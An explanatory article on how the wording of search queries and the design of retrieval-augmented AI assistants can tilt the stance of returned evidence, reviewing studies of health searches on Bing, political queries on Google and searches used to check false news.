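# Query framing and confirmation bias in search and retrieval-augmented answers

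## How the wording of a question selects the evidence

Query framing is the way the words of a search favour one answer over another. A leading query, such as "caffeine health risks", favours evidence of harm, while a broad query, such as "caffeine health risks and benefits", covers both sides. Framing matters for ordinary search engines, which return a list of pages, and for AI assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can affect a search because people choose the words. If a user's belief tilts the wording and the wording tilts the selection of documents, an assistant can return the user's own opinion with accurate citations. Whether assistants amplify, preserve or reduce that slant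 is an empirical question, and the answer depends on several separate steps.

Someone who thinks fairly well of nuclear energy might type "nuclear energy is good", while someone who distrusts it might type "nuclear energy is bad". Both phrases come from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which measures how such queries affect people's beliefs. If both people used an assistant that passed their words to a search engine unchanged, the first search might return pages on low carbon emissions and steady output, and the second might return pages on radioactive waste and construction costs. The assistant would then summarise each set of pages, with a link behind every sentence. Neither answer need contain a false statement, but one person would have read a case for nuclear energy and the other a case against it.

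Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before it searched. With that rewording, Ruth would probably have seen both sides, even though her own query was just as leading. Bing did not broaden every query this way, so users could not rely on it to do so.

### The chain from belief to answer

Between Ruth's opinion before the search and her opinion after it lie seven steps:

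1. **Belief.** Ruth starts with a view, perhaps a weak one.
2. **Wording.** She turns her curiosity into a query, and the view may colour the words.
3. **Rewriting.** The assistant may replace her words with one or more searches of its own.
4. **Retrieval.** The retriever, the component that scores documents against a query, returns the best matches. These have a stance mix: some share supports the claim, some share opposes it and the rest take no side.
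5. **Choice of passages.** The assistant keeps a few passages and drops the others.
6. **Written answer.** The language model turns the passages into prose, with its own order and emphasis.
7. **Updated belief.** Ruth reads the answer and gives it more or less weight.

Slant can enter at any of these steps and be removed at a later one, so the finished answer alone does not show what happened along the way. To address this problem, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, examine cases where an AI search agent begins with a wrong hypothesis and ends with a wrong answer. They check whether the agent failed to retrieve the opposing evidence, retrieved it but did not open it, or opened it and still answered wrongly. A better query would help in the first case but not in the last.

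### What relevance ranking optimises

A search engine sorts documents by how likely each is to be useful to the person who typed the query, following what information scientists call the probability ranking principle. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and traced its main difficulty to the way it considers each document independently. The mix of stances is a property of the whole set of results, so a score computed one document at a time does not account for it.

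Suppose an index holds twenty accurate pages about nuclear energy, ten supporting it and ten opposing it. For Ruth's query, the retriever gives every supporting page a 0.72 probability of relevance and every opposing page 0.70. An assistant that keeps the top five pages then receives only supporting ones. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show whether real retrievers favour pages that agree with the query. Real scores also vary among pages on the same side, so the result would seldom be this one-sided, but ranking pages and keeping only the top few does tend to magnify small differences in score.

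According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the most basic signal of relevance is that a page contains the same keywords as the query. Google's systems also match synonyms, so a search for "change laptop brightness" can find a page on how to adjust it, and they use signs of quality such as links from prominent websites. Google adds that its systems are "not designed to analyse" a page's viewpoint or political leaning. This is partly reassuring, as Google intends, because a system that ignores viewpoint is not deliberately promoting one. But such a system also has no direct means of correcting a page of results that all take one side. Words like "good" and "bad" can tilt the results because they are matched like any other keywords. Leung and Urminsky stress that echo chambers can persist even when a search provider treats all its users alike, because users type different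 queries.

Relevance is still a reasonable goal. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, to use Leung and Urminsky's example, gains nothing from a broader search that also returns its height. Their argument concerns questions for which narrow results leave out something informative.

### What a RAG assistant adds

A RAG assistant adds steps before and after ranking, starting with query rewriting. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. It may also draw on saved memories. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants can become a search for vegan restaurants there. This is useful for finding a restaurant, but on a contested question the same mechanism could in principle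 add a remembered opinion to a query that the user had worded neutrally. OpenAI's examples don't include such a case.

Some systems go further than swapping words. *RAGSmith* (2025), a framework for comparing RAG designs, describes a method in which a language model writes a short hypothetical answer and the system searches for documents that resemble it. The extra text helps when a query is short or vague, but it might make matters worse for Ruth. A hypothetical answer to "nuclear energy is good" would probably argue in favour, so the retriever would be matching a whole paragraph of one-sided text instead of a query with one leading word.

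Other systems send out many searches at once. Google's *AI features and your website* calls this "query fan-out": AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI search features, may issue several related searches across subtopics and data sources, which Google says lets them show a wider and more diverse set of links. Searches on different subtopics can still return pages that take the same stance. For example, searches on nuclear jobs, nuclear reliability and nuclear emissions could all return favourable pages. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ranking methods that penalise repetition: documents on one side of an issue can differ greatly in argument and wording, so removing near-duplicates does not limit how many of them are selected.

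After ranking the results, a RAG system selects passages and writes an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines a practical system that removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the query, prefers recent or specialised sources, and then has the model write an answer with a citation for each claim. Ruth may spot a dissenting title among the ten on an ordinary results page, but she usually can't tell from the assistant's answer that it dropped a passage. The model can also add a caveat from its training that none of the retrieved pages contained, so the writing step can widen the evidence as well as narrow it.

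### Two kinds of confirmation bias

"Confirmation bias" covers at least two habits, which Leung and Urminsky distinguish. People can form questions that are likely to return evidence they agree with, and they can give more attention or credit to such evidence when they see it. Ruth shows the first habit if she types "nuclear energy is good", even if she reads the results with an open mind. If she reads a balanced article and takes in only the half she likes, she shows the second.

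The distinction determines which remedies could work. Broader results should let Ruth change her mind if the only problem is how she worded her question, but they may not if she discounts whatever she dislikes. Leung and Urminsky expect such discounting to be worse on topics where people actively resist changing their beliefs, but they think that in many everyday searches people want to know the answer and slant their questions without noticing. Urminsky made the point informally in *Should AI Disagree with You?*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode, saying that people's preconceptions affect how they frame a question even when they don't intend it.

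Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views over information that does not. On a results page, it can be seen in the links a person opens. An assistant that reads the pages and writes a single answer takes most of that choice away from the user. This could reduce selective exposure, or it could just move the selection to where the user cannot see it.

Some AI researchers also apply the term "confirmation bias" to language models. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines this bias as a model's systematic tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a prompt. Its example is the question "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which presupposes a harm that does not exist. A model can show this tendency without holding beliefs in the human sense and without searching for anything. Below, "confirmation bias" refers to the bias in people.

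### The positive test strategy

People can ask leading questions even when they are curious and have no wish to be flattered. The best-known explanation starts from a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told the student whether it followed the rule, which was simply "three numbers in increasing order".

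A student who suspects the rule is "numbers that go up by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. Every other set that goes up by two will also fit, because the actual rule is any increasing numbers. The student can keep collecting confirmations without learning that the guess is too narrow. Only a set that breaks the guess but obeys the rule, such as 2, 4, 7, reveals the error. Most of the students announced a wrong rule before they found the right one, if they found it at all.

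Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people follow a positive test strategy. They test a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a property will appear, or at cases where the property is already known to be present. Many psychologists had taken this behavior as a sign that people seek to be proved right. Klayman and Ha thought that interpretation too harsh, because someone who wants to find mistakes can use the same strategy. A good tester needs the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, and these are often among the cases where the hypothesis predicts the property.

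To illustrate their reasoning, suppose an illness affects 100 people in a population of 10,000, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people as likely sufferers, 50 of them correctly. Of the 100 people picked out, 50 are healthy, so checking one at random (a positive test) exposes an error half the time. Of the 9,900 passed over, 50 are ill, so checking one of them (a negative test) exposes an error about once in 200 tries. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to expose an error. More generally, if the illness and the hypothesis each cover a share *p* of the population, the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. The positive test has the advantage whenever *p* is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people try to predict or explain are in the minority. Wason designed his puzzle so that positive testing would fail, with the guess lying wholly inside the true rule.

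Typing "nuclear energy is good" looks like a positive test, since Ruth searches where support for the claim ought to be. But the defence is weaker here because her test can hardly fail, whereas the doctor's fails if a patient picked out as ill turns out to be healthy. On a contested subject the web has plenty of pages on each side, and a ranking by relevance to her words may return supporting pages whether or not the evidence as a whole favours the claim. She learns that support exists, which she could have assumed. The strategy is more useful for claims that almost nobody defends, because pages that rebut a claim also repeat its words, so a search for the claim can return mostly rebuttals.

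### Four possible outcomes

On a scale from 0 (strongly against nuclear energy) to 10 (strongly in favour), Ruth starts at 7 and Karl at 3. In this illustration, a fair reading of all the evidence would put anyone at 5. A search could leave them in any of these positions.

| What the search does | Ruth, from 7 | Karl, from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user's view | 6 | 4 |
| Preserves it | 7 | 3 |
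| Amplifies it | 8 | 2 |
| Replaces it with the system's own lean (here, in favour) | 8 | 8 |

Writers on echo chambers often confuse these. Studying only Ruth would not distinguish amplification from a system that favours nuclear energy, since both take her to 8. Karl's result distinguishes them. A study therefore needs queries from both directions to attribute the effect to the user's wording. It also needs to measure people's initial beliefs. An experiment that randomly assigns opposite queries and measures beliefs only afterwards can show that wording matters, but it cannot show whether people who choose their own words become more extreme.

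Leung and Urminsky mainly describe an effect in which people's existing beliefs are preserved, changing less than they would have after a broader search. They contrast this with work on filter bubbles and on search engines that sway elections, where the slant comes from the system. In practice, both the user's search and the system can contribute to the slant. Yang and colleagues point out that language models may have their own leanings on controversial issues, and that when a model's leaning matches that of the retrieved documents, the answer's stance may reflect both.

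Keeping a view is not a fault if the view was right. If the evidence had put a fair reader at 7, Ruth's unchanged view would be the good result and Karl's would be the bad one.

### Why accurate citations do not guarantee a fair selection

OpenAI's help page advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is a good way to catch invented or garbled claims. It tests one claim at a time for faithfulness, the degree to which an answer contains only what its retrieved documents support.

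One answer drawn from the earlier index of twenty accurate pages cites five supporting pages. Another cites two supporting pages, two opposing pages and a neutral overview added to the index. If both report their sources correctly, all five citations in each answer pass a check. Checking the first answer's links, however carefully, won't show a reader the opposing pages or the overview that it leaves out. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures for RAG systems: an answer can faithfully restate a one-sided context and still score well.

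Researchers have begun to measure qualities other than faithfulness. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) rates separately whether a citation reports its source correctly and whether the source is suitable, and includes a case with top marks for the first and bottom marks for the second. The suitability rating catches a commercial blog cited as medical evidence, but it would not catch five excellent sources that all argue for the same side, because suitability, like faithfulness, is judged one source at a time. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) comes closer by also reporting recall, the share of papers that should be cited that the system found. Recall captures omissions, but somebody must first decide which papers should be cited.

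For a contested question that decision is hard. Representative coverage does not have to give each side equal space, since an even split would misreport evidence that mostly favors one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing in the news, lists the complete absence of other perspectives and large differences in the space given to each view among the signs of cherry-picking. A reader who checks an answer link by link can miss both signs, because they appear only in the answer as a whole. Ruth would learn more about what her answer omits by typing Karl's query than by opening all five of her own links, although she would still have to judge how much weight the other case deserves.

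## Yes-or-no health questions in Bing's search logs

Search results are easier to judge for health questions than for a topic like nuclear energy, where nobody can say exactly what mix of stances a search should return. Doctors agree on the answers to many health questions, so a researcher can compare the results with those answers. White (2013) did this for yes-or-no medical questions in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, using the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. White and colleagues at Microsoft Research then extended the research to questions about whether treatments work. The data come from a time before AI summaries appeared above the links on health queries, when Bing returned a list of links and left the reading to the user. But these studies are still among the few that trace a slant from web pages through the search ranking to what users click and believe.

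White surveyed people about searches they had made, had human judges label the engine's results and their captions (the short text under each link), and used the logs to study behaviour on a large scale. White treated physicians' consensus answers as the truth. The engine strongly favoured one answer, usually yes, whether or not yes was right. Searchers also favoured positive information, more than the physicians' answers warranted.

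White and Horvitz, in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, describe searchers' accuracy in the log study as near random. Horvitz, Awadallah and White (2018), in *Compensating for individualized bias of search users*, a Microsoft patent, report that people searching for diagnostic answers got the right one about half the time. Guessing would do as well on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. White (2014), in *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, asked people for their beliefs before and after a search and found that the beliefs moved only slightly.

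### Results compared with the medical evidence

Answers that are usually "yes" are biased only if the true answer is "yes" less often. To measure this difference for treatments, White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, used reviews by Cochrane, whose expert panels pool the clinical trials on a treatment, as the source of true answers. They matched 268 reviews to 1,342 differently worded questions that Bing users had typed between July and September 2013, such as "does zinc help colds".

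According to the reviews, 45.5% of the treatments helped (about half of these only "might help"), 26.9% did not help and 25.0% had inconclusive evidence. White and Hassan excluded the few treatments on which they disagreed about the review's conclusion. Bing's top ten results were much more favorable to the treatments, with 80.7% reporting that the treatment helped, 12.3% inconclusive and only 7.0% reporting that it did not help. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) quote these shares in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* as the model for their own experiment.

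### What the web contains and how the engine ranks it

Part of the bias was present before ranking. White and Hassan found significant bias in Bing's index, the store of pages it could choose from. When Pogacar and colleagues collected pages through Bing, Yahoo and Google, they struggled to find eight pages stating that the treatment does not work for some treatments, and made up the number with pages on side effects or possible harms. People who believe in a remedy probably have more reason to write about it than people who don't. Even an unbiased retriever would return mostly favourable pages from such an index.

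White and Hassan also found that certain ranking signals and query words, such as "help", added to the lean. Horvitz and colleagues suggest why in their patent. People ask whether acid reflux can cause back pain, but hardly anyone asks whether the two are unrelated. A ranking method may then treat a page saying that reflux can cause back pain as closer to the question than a page saying that it cannot. "Can" and "help" are also colloquial, and authoritative medical pages are more likely to use a word like "treat". The usual way of asking a question thus follows Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, and it can produce a leading query even when the person typing has no opinion.

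Search engines rank results partly by what earlier users clicked, and White (2014) points out that beliefs which affect those clicks can skew the ranking once the engine combines clicks from many people. This makes it hard to say how much of the bias comes from content, ranking or clicks, since some of the ranking bias may come from earlier clicks.

On average, Bing's lean towards favourable pages seems to come more from which pages it picked than from how it ordered them. White and Horvitz took 201 treatment questions, split equally between treatments that help, treatments that don't and inconclusive cases, and had outside judges rate each page from 0 (the treatment certainly fails) to 100 (it certainly works). The average rating was 63.1 for the top-ranked page, 63.6 for the top three and 63.7 for the top eight. If Bing had been ranking favourable pages first, the top-ranked page should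 have scored higher than the rest.

Over the top eight results, the ratings averaged 67.9 for treatments that work and 57.1 for treatments that don't, so they followed the truth a little, but even the lower average was on the favourable side of the midpoint. The top result gave the correct answer for only 34.1% of the questions. Guessing would score 33.3%, since there were three possible answers in equal numbers.

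### What people clicked and came to believe

The clicks in search logs don't show what users believe, so White and Horvitz recruited people online and asked them. Each participant rated a treatment from 0 to 100, saw Bing's results for a ready-made query, opened as many links as they liked, and rated the treatment again. White and Horvitz filtered out hasty answers, which left 1,890 search tasks. Before seeing any results, participants leaned towards "helps", with an average rating of 60.7, although only a third of the treatments worked.

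White and Horvitz then ran a version with new participants that removed the search engine's bias. For 40 treatments, they built results pages with equal numbers of links for and against the treatment, in random order. The table groups participants by their belief before searching, with ratings below 30 counted as "does not help" and those above 70 as "helps".

| Belief before searching | Clicks on "helps" pages, Bing's results | Clicks on "helps" pages, balanced results | Average belief before and after, Bing's results | Average belief before and after, balanced results |
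|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not help | 39.3% | 35.4% | 13 → 49 | 12 → 39 |
| Inconclusive | 61.4% | 58.7% | 52 → 66 | 53 → 60 |
| Helps | 75.3% | 70.4% | 87 → 81 | 87 → 81 |

The balanced results separate a preference for yes from selective exposure, which are mixed together in the logs. Undecided people gave 58.7% of their clicks to favourable pages when only half the pages were favourable, which suggests a modest preference for yes. Believers gave favourable pages 70.4% of their clicks, and doubters gave them 35.4%. That gap of 35 percentage points is selective exposure in the sense used earlier, and it is about four times the undecided group's excess over 50%. Balancing the page hardly reduced the gap. With Bing's own results, believers and doubters also spent longer on pages that shared their view, about 40 seconds compared with about 30 on pages that didn't.

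Yet the beliefs of the two groups moved closer together. With Bing's results, the gap between the average doubter and the average believer shrank from 74 points to 32, and with balanced results it shrank from 75 to 41. There is no sign of amplification in these averages. Doubters moved a long way towards the favourable content, while believers became slightly less convinced. White and Horvitz suggest that exposure to opposing material moderated people's views, since almost every results page contained something that contradicted the participant's belief.

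I would not rely heavily on that convergence alone, because someone who starts at 13 has little room to move down, and careless ratings also drift towards the middle. The averages also cover only people who clicked a link, which participants did in only about 40% of tasks. Across all the tasks, the most convinced participants usually kept their beliefs. Of the ratings that began in the lowest band, around 0, 85% ended there, and 73% of those that began around 100 ended around 100.

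Overall, beliefs changed in about two-thirds of tasks, mostly by 20 points or less. With Bing's results, they moved towards "helps" in 53.1% of tasks and away from it in 16.8%. With balanced results, the figures were 43.3% and 25.2%. Bing's bias towards "helps" therefore probably did influence people, but their beliefs still moved towards "helps" more often than away from it when the results were balanced.

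These changes in belief did not make people more accurate. Participants were right before searching in 35.6% of tasks, and they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Their confidence still rose. Those who were most confident at the start changed their ratings least.

### Results stacked towards the wrong answer

White and Horvitz's participants may have kept their first rating because they had just typed it in. Pogacar and colleagues avoided asking about prior beliefs because a participant who changed position would have had to admit to the experimenter that the first answer was wrong. Instead, they compared people who saw search results with people who saw none.

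The 60 participants, all students, judged ten treatments, of which five work and five don't, as "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive". They judged two treatments without search results and the other eight with ten results each, either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. Every participant went through all the conditions, and the design rotated the treatments across conditions.

Without search results, participants chose correctly 43% of the time. Results that leaned towards the truth raised this to 65%, and results that leaned the other way lowered it to 23%, which is worse than guessing. The share of answers that were the exact opposite of the truth, such as "helps" for a useless treatment, rose from 20% without results to between 35% and 41% when the results leaned the wrong way. When the question was whether cinnamon helps diabetes, half the answers given without results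 were correct, but none of those given after misleading results were.

The misleading pages still included two correct results, one of them always in the top three, but participants seldom answered correctly after seeing them. Moving the first correct result from third place to first made no difference to accuracy when the other results were mostly wrong. When they were mostly right, accuracy was 70% with a correct result on top and 59% with two wrong ones above it, a difference that could be due to chance. Here, too, the mix of stances seems to have mattered more than the order. Participants who said they knew the treatment well scored 34% on misleading results, compared with 20% for other participants, but they did no better than people who had seen no results.

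This seems to contradict White's finding that searches barely change beliefs. Much of the difference probably comes from how lopsided the results were and what was measured. An eight-to-two split is far more lopsided than the balanced pages of White and Horvitz, and Pogacar and colleagues compared the accuracy of groups of answers without tracking whether anyone changed their mind. White (2014) had also found larger effects when the results were stacked toward one answer. Pogacar and colleagues report that accuracy in that study reached 74.9% when the true answer was yes and every yes page ranked above every no page, but only 63.1% when the true answer was no and every no page ranked above every yes page.

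The eight-to-two split is realistic, since White and Hassan found that 80.7% of results on Bing were favourable. A typical results page for a treatment that doesn't work could therefore resemble the misleading condition, although 80.7% is an average over all treatments and the figure for ineffective ones may be lower.

### A lean towards yes and agreement with the searcher

One person who searches for "does zinc help colds" may already believe it does, while another may want to talk a relative out of buying it. Both get the same favourable pages, which confirm the first person's view and challenge the second's. A count of yes answers therefore cannot show whether a search engine's results match its users' beliefs. In the terms of the earlier table, Bing's lean towards yes is closest to a system that replaces people's views with its own. Users would often experience this as agreement, because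 most people also start out hopeful about treatments.

The logs don't show which kind of person typed the query or what they concluded. Someone may open a page to disagree with it, or read the captions and leave without clicking. White and Horvitz measured belief directly, but they supplied the queries, so they could not observe whether belief had biased the wording. They found confirmation bias only in what people clicked and how they read.

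In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave 117 participants stories about a friend considering a treatment and let them write their own queries on whichever search engine they preferred. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Of their answers, 47% were correct, 34% overrated the treatment and 19% underrated it. Participants had almost as many chances to underrate a treatment as to overrate one, so the mix of questions does not explain the imbalance. Education and age made no significant difference.

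Participants took 31% of their answers from PubMed, a database of medical research. These answers had the lowest accuracy of any major source and the highest rate of overrating, so disreputable websites were not to blame for the lean towards yes. Hashavit and colleagues also found a positive lean in the papers that PubMed returned. An assistant that used only scientific papers could therefore still lean towards yes.

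In a small additional test, Hashavit and colleagues tried to bias the wording of participants' queries. Some stories said that the friend had heard the treatment was ineffective and wanted help confirming it. Participants still typed neutral queries such as "melatonin and dementia", and they did no better or worse than the others. This is evidence against the idea that people's beliefs directly shape how they word their queries. But the doubt belonged to a fictional friend, and participants were paid for correct answers, whereas people searching on their own behalf bring their own beliefs and have no such incentive.

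## Slanted political queries on web search engines

White and Hassan could compare Bing's results with correct answers from medical trials. Abortion and immigration have no such standard, so researchers who study political searches usually ask whether people on the left and right get different results, which is separate from what they then click. The results could differ because the search engine personalises them, using what it knows about each person. If this hides opposing views, the person is in what critics call a filter bubble. The results could also differ because people type different words.

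There is little evidence of political personalisation in search results. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist whose university has looked for it on Google since 2013, told Stening (2023), "We just don't see it", in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*. A Swedish project described in Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Filter Bubbles and Ideological Segregation Online* similarly concluded that different people who type the same terms on political topics get much the same results. The studies appear to disagree on the effect of wording.

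### Choosing a query from one's own side

The Swedish project then tested whether people choose queries that match their politics, and whether Google returns pages that match the political slant of those queries. In *The search query filter bubble*, Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023) wrote Swedish queries on eight topics and had 16 people rate them from 1 (left-wing) to 7 (right-wing). They kept six queries per topic, which on immigration ranged from "immigration a gain", rated 2.5, to "immigration repatriation", rated 6.1. Another 54 people, with an average age of 23, picked the query they would normally use on each topic.

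Participants on both the left and the right tended to pick queries that matched their political leaning. The link was statistically significant on every topic except Islam. On the other seven, political leaning, age and sex together explained 12% to 39% of the variation in people's choices.

For the second test, Ekström and colleagues entered all 48 queries into Google and printed the top six links for each, leaving out the query. They asked 15 new people to sort the printouts on each topic from politically left to right. The rated slant of the queries had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking of their results. The same searches on several computers gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the wording of the queries caused the differences.

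A person's politics are less strongly linked to their search results than either test alone suggests. If politics affected the results only through the choice of query, multiplying the correlation between politics and query by the correlation between query and results would give a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between politics and results, depending on the topic.

Even that may be too high for ordinary searches, because participants had to choose from a list of mostly slanted queries. Ekström and colleagues first looked for real queries on Google Trends, but most were neutral, such as "immigration 2021", so they wrote their own from phrases in news coverage. At least two participants said they might not have used any of the listed queries. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people use slanted queries, but not how often they use them. In the health study by Hashavit and colleagues,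 people who wrote their own queries typed neutral ones even when the story encouraged slanted ones.

The sorting task also only ranks the printouts, so the most right-wing of the six might be just slightly to the right of the others. The raters may have placed pages about repatriation on the right because it is a right-wing topic, regardless of the pages' stance.

Ekström and colleagues also describe an earlier eye-tracking experiment from the same project, in which 48 partisans viewed mock Google results with a controlled mix of political leanings. Participants looked longer at links from their own side and were more likely to click them. Ekström and colleagues suggest that slanted queries and selective clicking could reinforce each other in a "self-imposed filter bubble". However, neither experiment measured whether people's views changed, so the results don't show whether these habits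 strengthen existing views or only preserve them.

### Adding a politician's name

Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, compared slanted queries with neutral ones. In September 2024, they searched for 57 debate topics on the news searches of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They entered each topic alone as the neutral query, with "Biden" added as the left-leaning query, and with "Trump" added as the right-leaning query. They scored the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets on a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right and grades their factual reliability.

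Adding "Trump" to a query brought up more left-leaning outlets on all three search engines, the opposite of what would be expected if results followed the query's slant. Adding "Biden" made no significant difference. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be balancing slanted queries, or that partisan outlets may write more about their opponents than about their allies. Under either explanation, adding "Biden" should have brought up more right-leaning outlets, which did not happen, although Poudel and Weninger suggest that left-leaning outlets are especially prone to covering opponents.

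Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google did, whatever the query. All three mostly returned sources with high reliability ratings. "Biden" queries returned slightly less reliable sources than neutral queries did, but the drop for "Trump" queries was too small to be sure of.

Poudel and Weninger's source ratings don't support their conclusion that political queries often reinforce "ideological silos". They also found that headlines varied more when the query included a politician's name, but this doesn't measure the headlines' stance.

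A politician's name is also a poor indicator of the user's stance. Trump's critics and supporters might both type "abortion Trump", and Poudel and Weninger acknowledge that the names do not indicate the user's ideology. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about leading queries such as "nuclear energy is bad", "Trump won" or "Biden won". Leung and Urminsky examined searches for the last two state by state.

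Other audits from 2024 suggest that search engines have political leanings of their own, though the findings depend on what researchers measure. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) reports that Google and Bing both favoured left-leaning media before the US election, but the degree differed between queries about Democrats and queries about Republicans. The user's location had little effect on the ordinary results. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) examined the topics in the results instead of the outlets. They found that Google strongly favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters, while other search engines favoured Democratic ones. In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past elections or media attention would predict. Because of such leanings,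 a study of query wording needs queries from both sides.

### Different questions about the same candidates

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, let people write their own queries and found that Google largely evened out the differences. They asked 1,045 liberals and conservatives in California, Ohio and Texas for five queries each that they would use to find out about a Senate candidate. After balancing the groups, Trielli and Diakopoulos ran the 1,878 distinct queries the day before the election in a logged-out browser with no search history, which ruled out personalisation based on past behaviour.

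Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 distinct queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, for an overlap of 29/170, or 0.17. Those searches returned 1,056 distinct links for conservatives and 838 for liberals, with 365 in common, for an overlap of 365/838, or 0.44. Across all six candidates, overlap averaged 0.171 for queries and 0.448 for results. Removing the queries that both groups had used lowered the overlap in results by only 16%. The two groups also saw each website about equally often, with an average correlation of 0.985.

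Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a mainstreaming effect, but the comparison of overlaps probably exaggerates it. Two queries that ask for the same thing in different words count as completely different, so results would overlap more than queries even if the engine did nothing to bring the groups together. Also, only a limited number of websites have useful pages about a given candidate. On average, ten websites accounted for 54% of appearances in the results. Trielli and Diakopoulos accept that a small pool of sources may explain the effect.

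The queries were also rarely slanted. Of the 3,680 queries categorised in the study, about 54% contained only the candidate's name or basic details of the election, and only 1% were about whether the candidate was good or bad. Liberals' and conservatives' queries differed mostly in subject. For the California Democrat, for example, liberals asked more about her positions and her opponent, and conservatives asked more about her background. The study therefore shows that people who ask about different aspects of a candidate see similar sources, but it does not show that Google neutralises leading queries.

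This removes most of the apparent conflict with the Swedish experiment. Slanted phrases can change the results, but people who write their own queries may seldom use them. The studies also used different measures. Ekström and colleagues asked people to judge the political leaning of whole results pages, while Trielli and Diakopoulos counted links and websites. The same newspaper could appear in both groups' results with articles that take opposite sides.

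### What people saw and what they visited

Both of those experiments gave people an artificial task. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, instead recorded Americans' real searches during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons. Participants installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw, and the researchers collected records of the pages they visited. The 2022 version includes search results from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The version that *Nature* published in 2023 had samples of 275 and 418, according to Stening.

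Robertson and colleagues scored each news website from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

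The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was about the size of the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The sites people visited differed more than their search results did, and their browsing as a whole differed most.

The first row combines any effects of wording and personalisation. To separate them, Robertson and colleagues analysed which words tended to occur together in the queries and included these patterns in their statistical models. In both years, the text of the queries was related to the political leaning of the results. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but this difference was no longer significant once the models accounted for the queries. They conclude that there was no filter bubble, which is fair as a conclusion about personalisation, but the same result suggests that some of the small gap came from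 what people typed.

The gap puts a rough limit on how far wording tilted the choice of news outlets in these searches, but not on its effect on the results for a single contested question. Everyday searches cover many subjects, so an average could hide a large effect in a few of them. The scores also apply to whole websites, so they too would not distinguish between opposing articles in the same newspaper.

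After accounting for queries, strong Republicans still chose more right-leaning sources from Google's results than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no comparable difference from independents. The gap between strong Republicans and independents may not apply when an AI assistant chooses the pages.

### Searching to check a false story

Unreliable news was rare in those everyday searches, appearing on about 2% of results pages in 2018 and under 1% in 2020. But it is much more common when people look up a false story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching helps people recognise such stories. In five experiments, participants read popular news articles and judged whether they were true, with or without encouragement to search online first.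 The researchers compared participants' answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

In the first experiment, encouraging participants to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of about 19%. In the next three experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching, and the increases were between 6.6 and 7.1 points. One of these experiments used articles several months old, and another used articles about COVID-19. In the fifth experiment, which used a stricter check that people had searched, the increase was 10.7 points.

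In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to false. Many of those who changed their minds had started out doubting the article, so this effect differs from a search confirming people's own opinions.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality websites, by 8 to 23 points. The effect on true articles from mainstream websites was inconsistent, perhaps because most people believed them anyway. Participants may have taken similar stories elsewhere as confirmation, whether or not the original was accurate.

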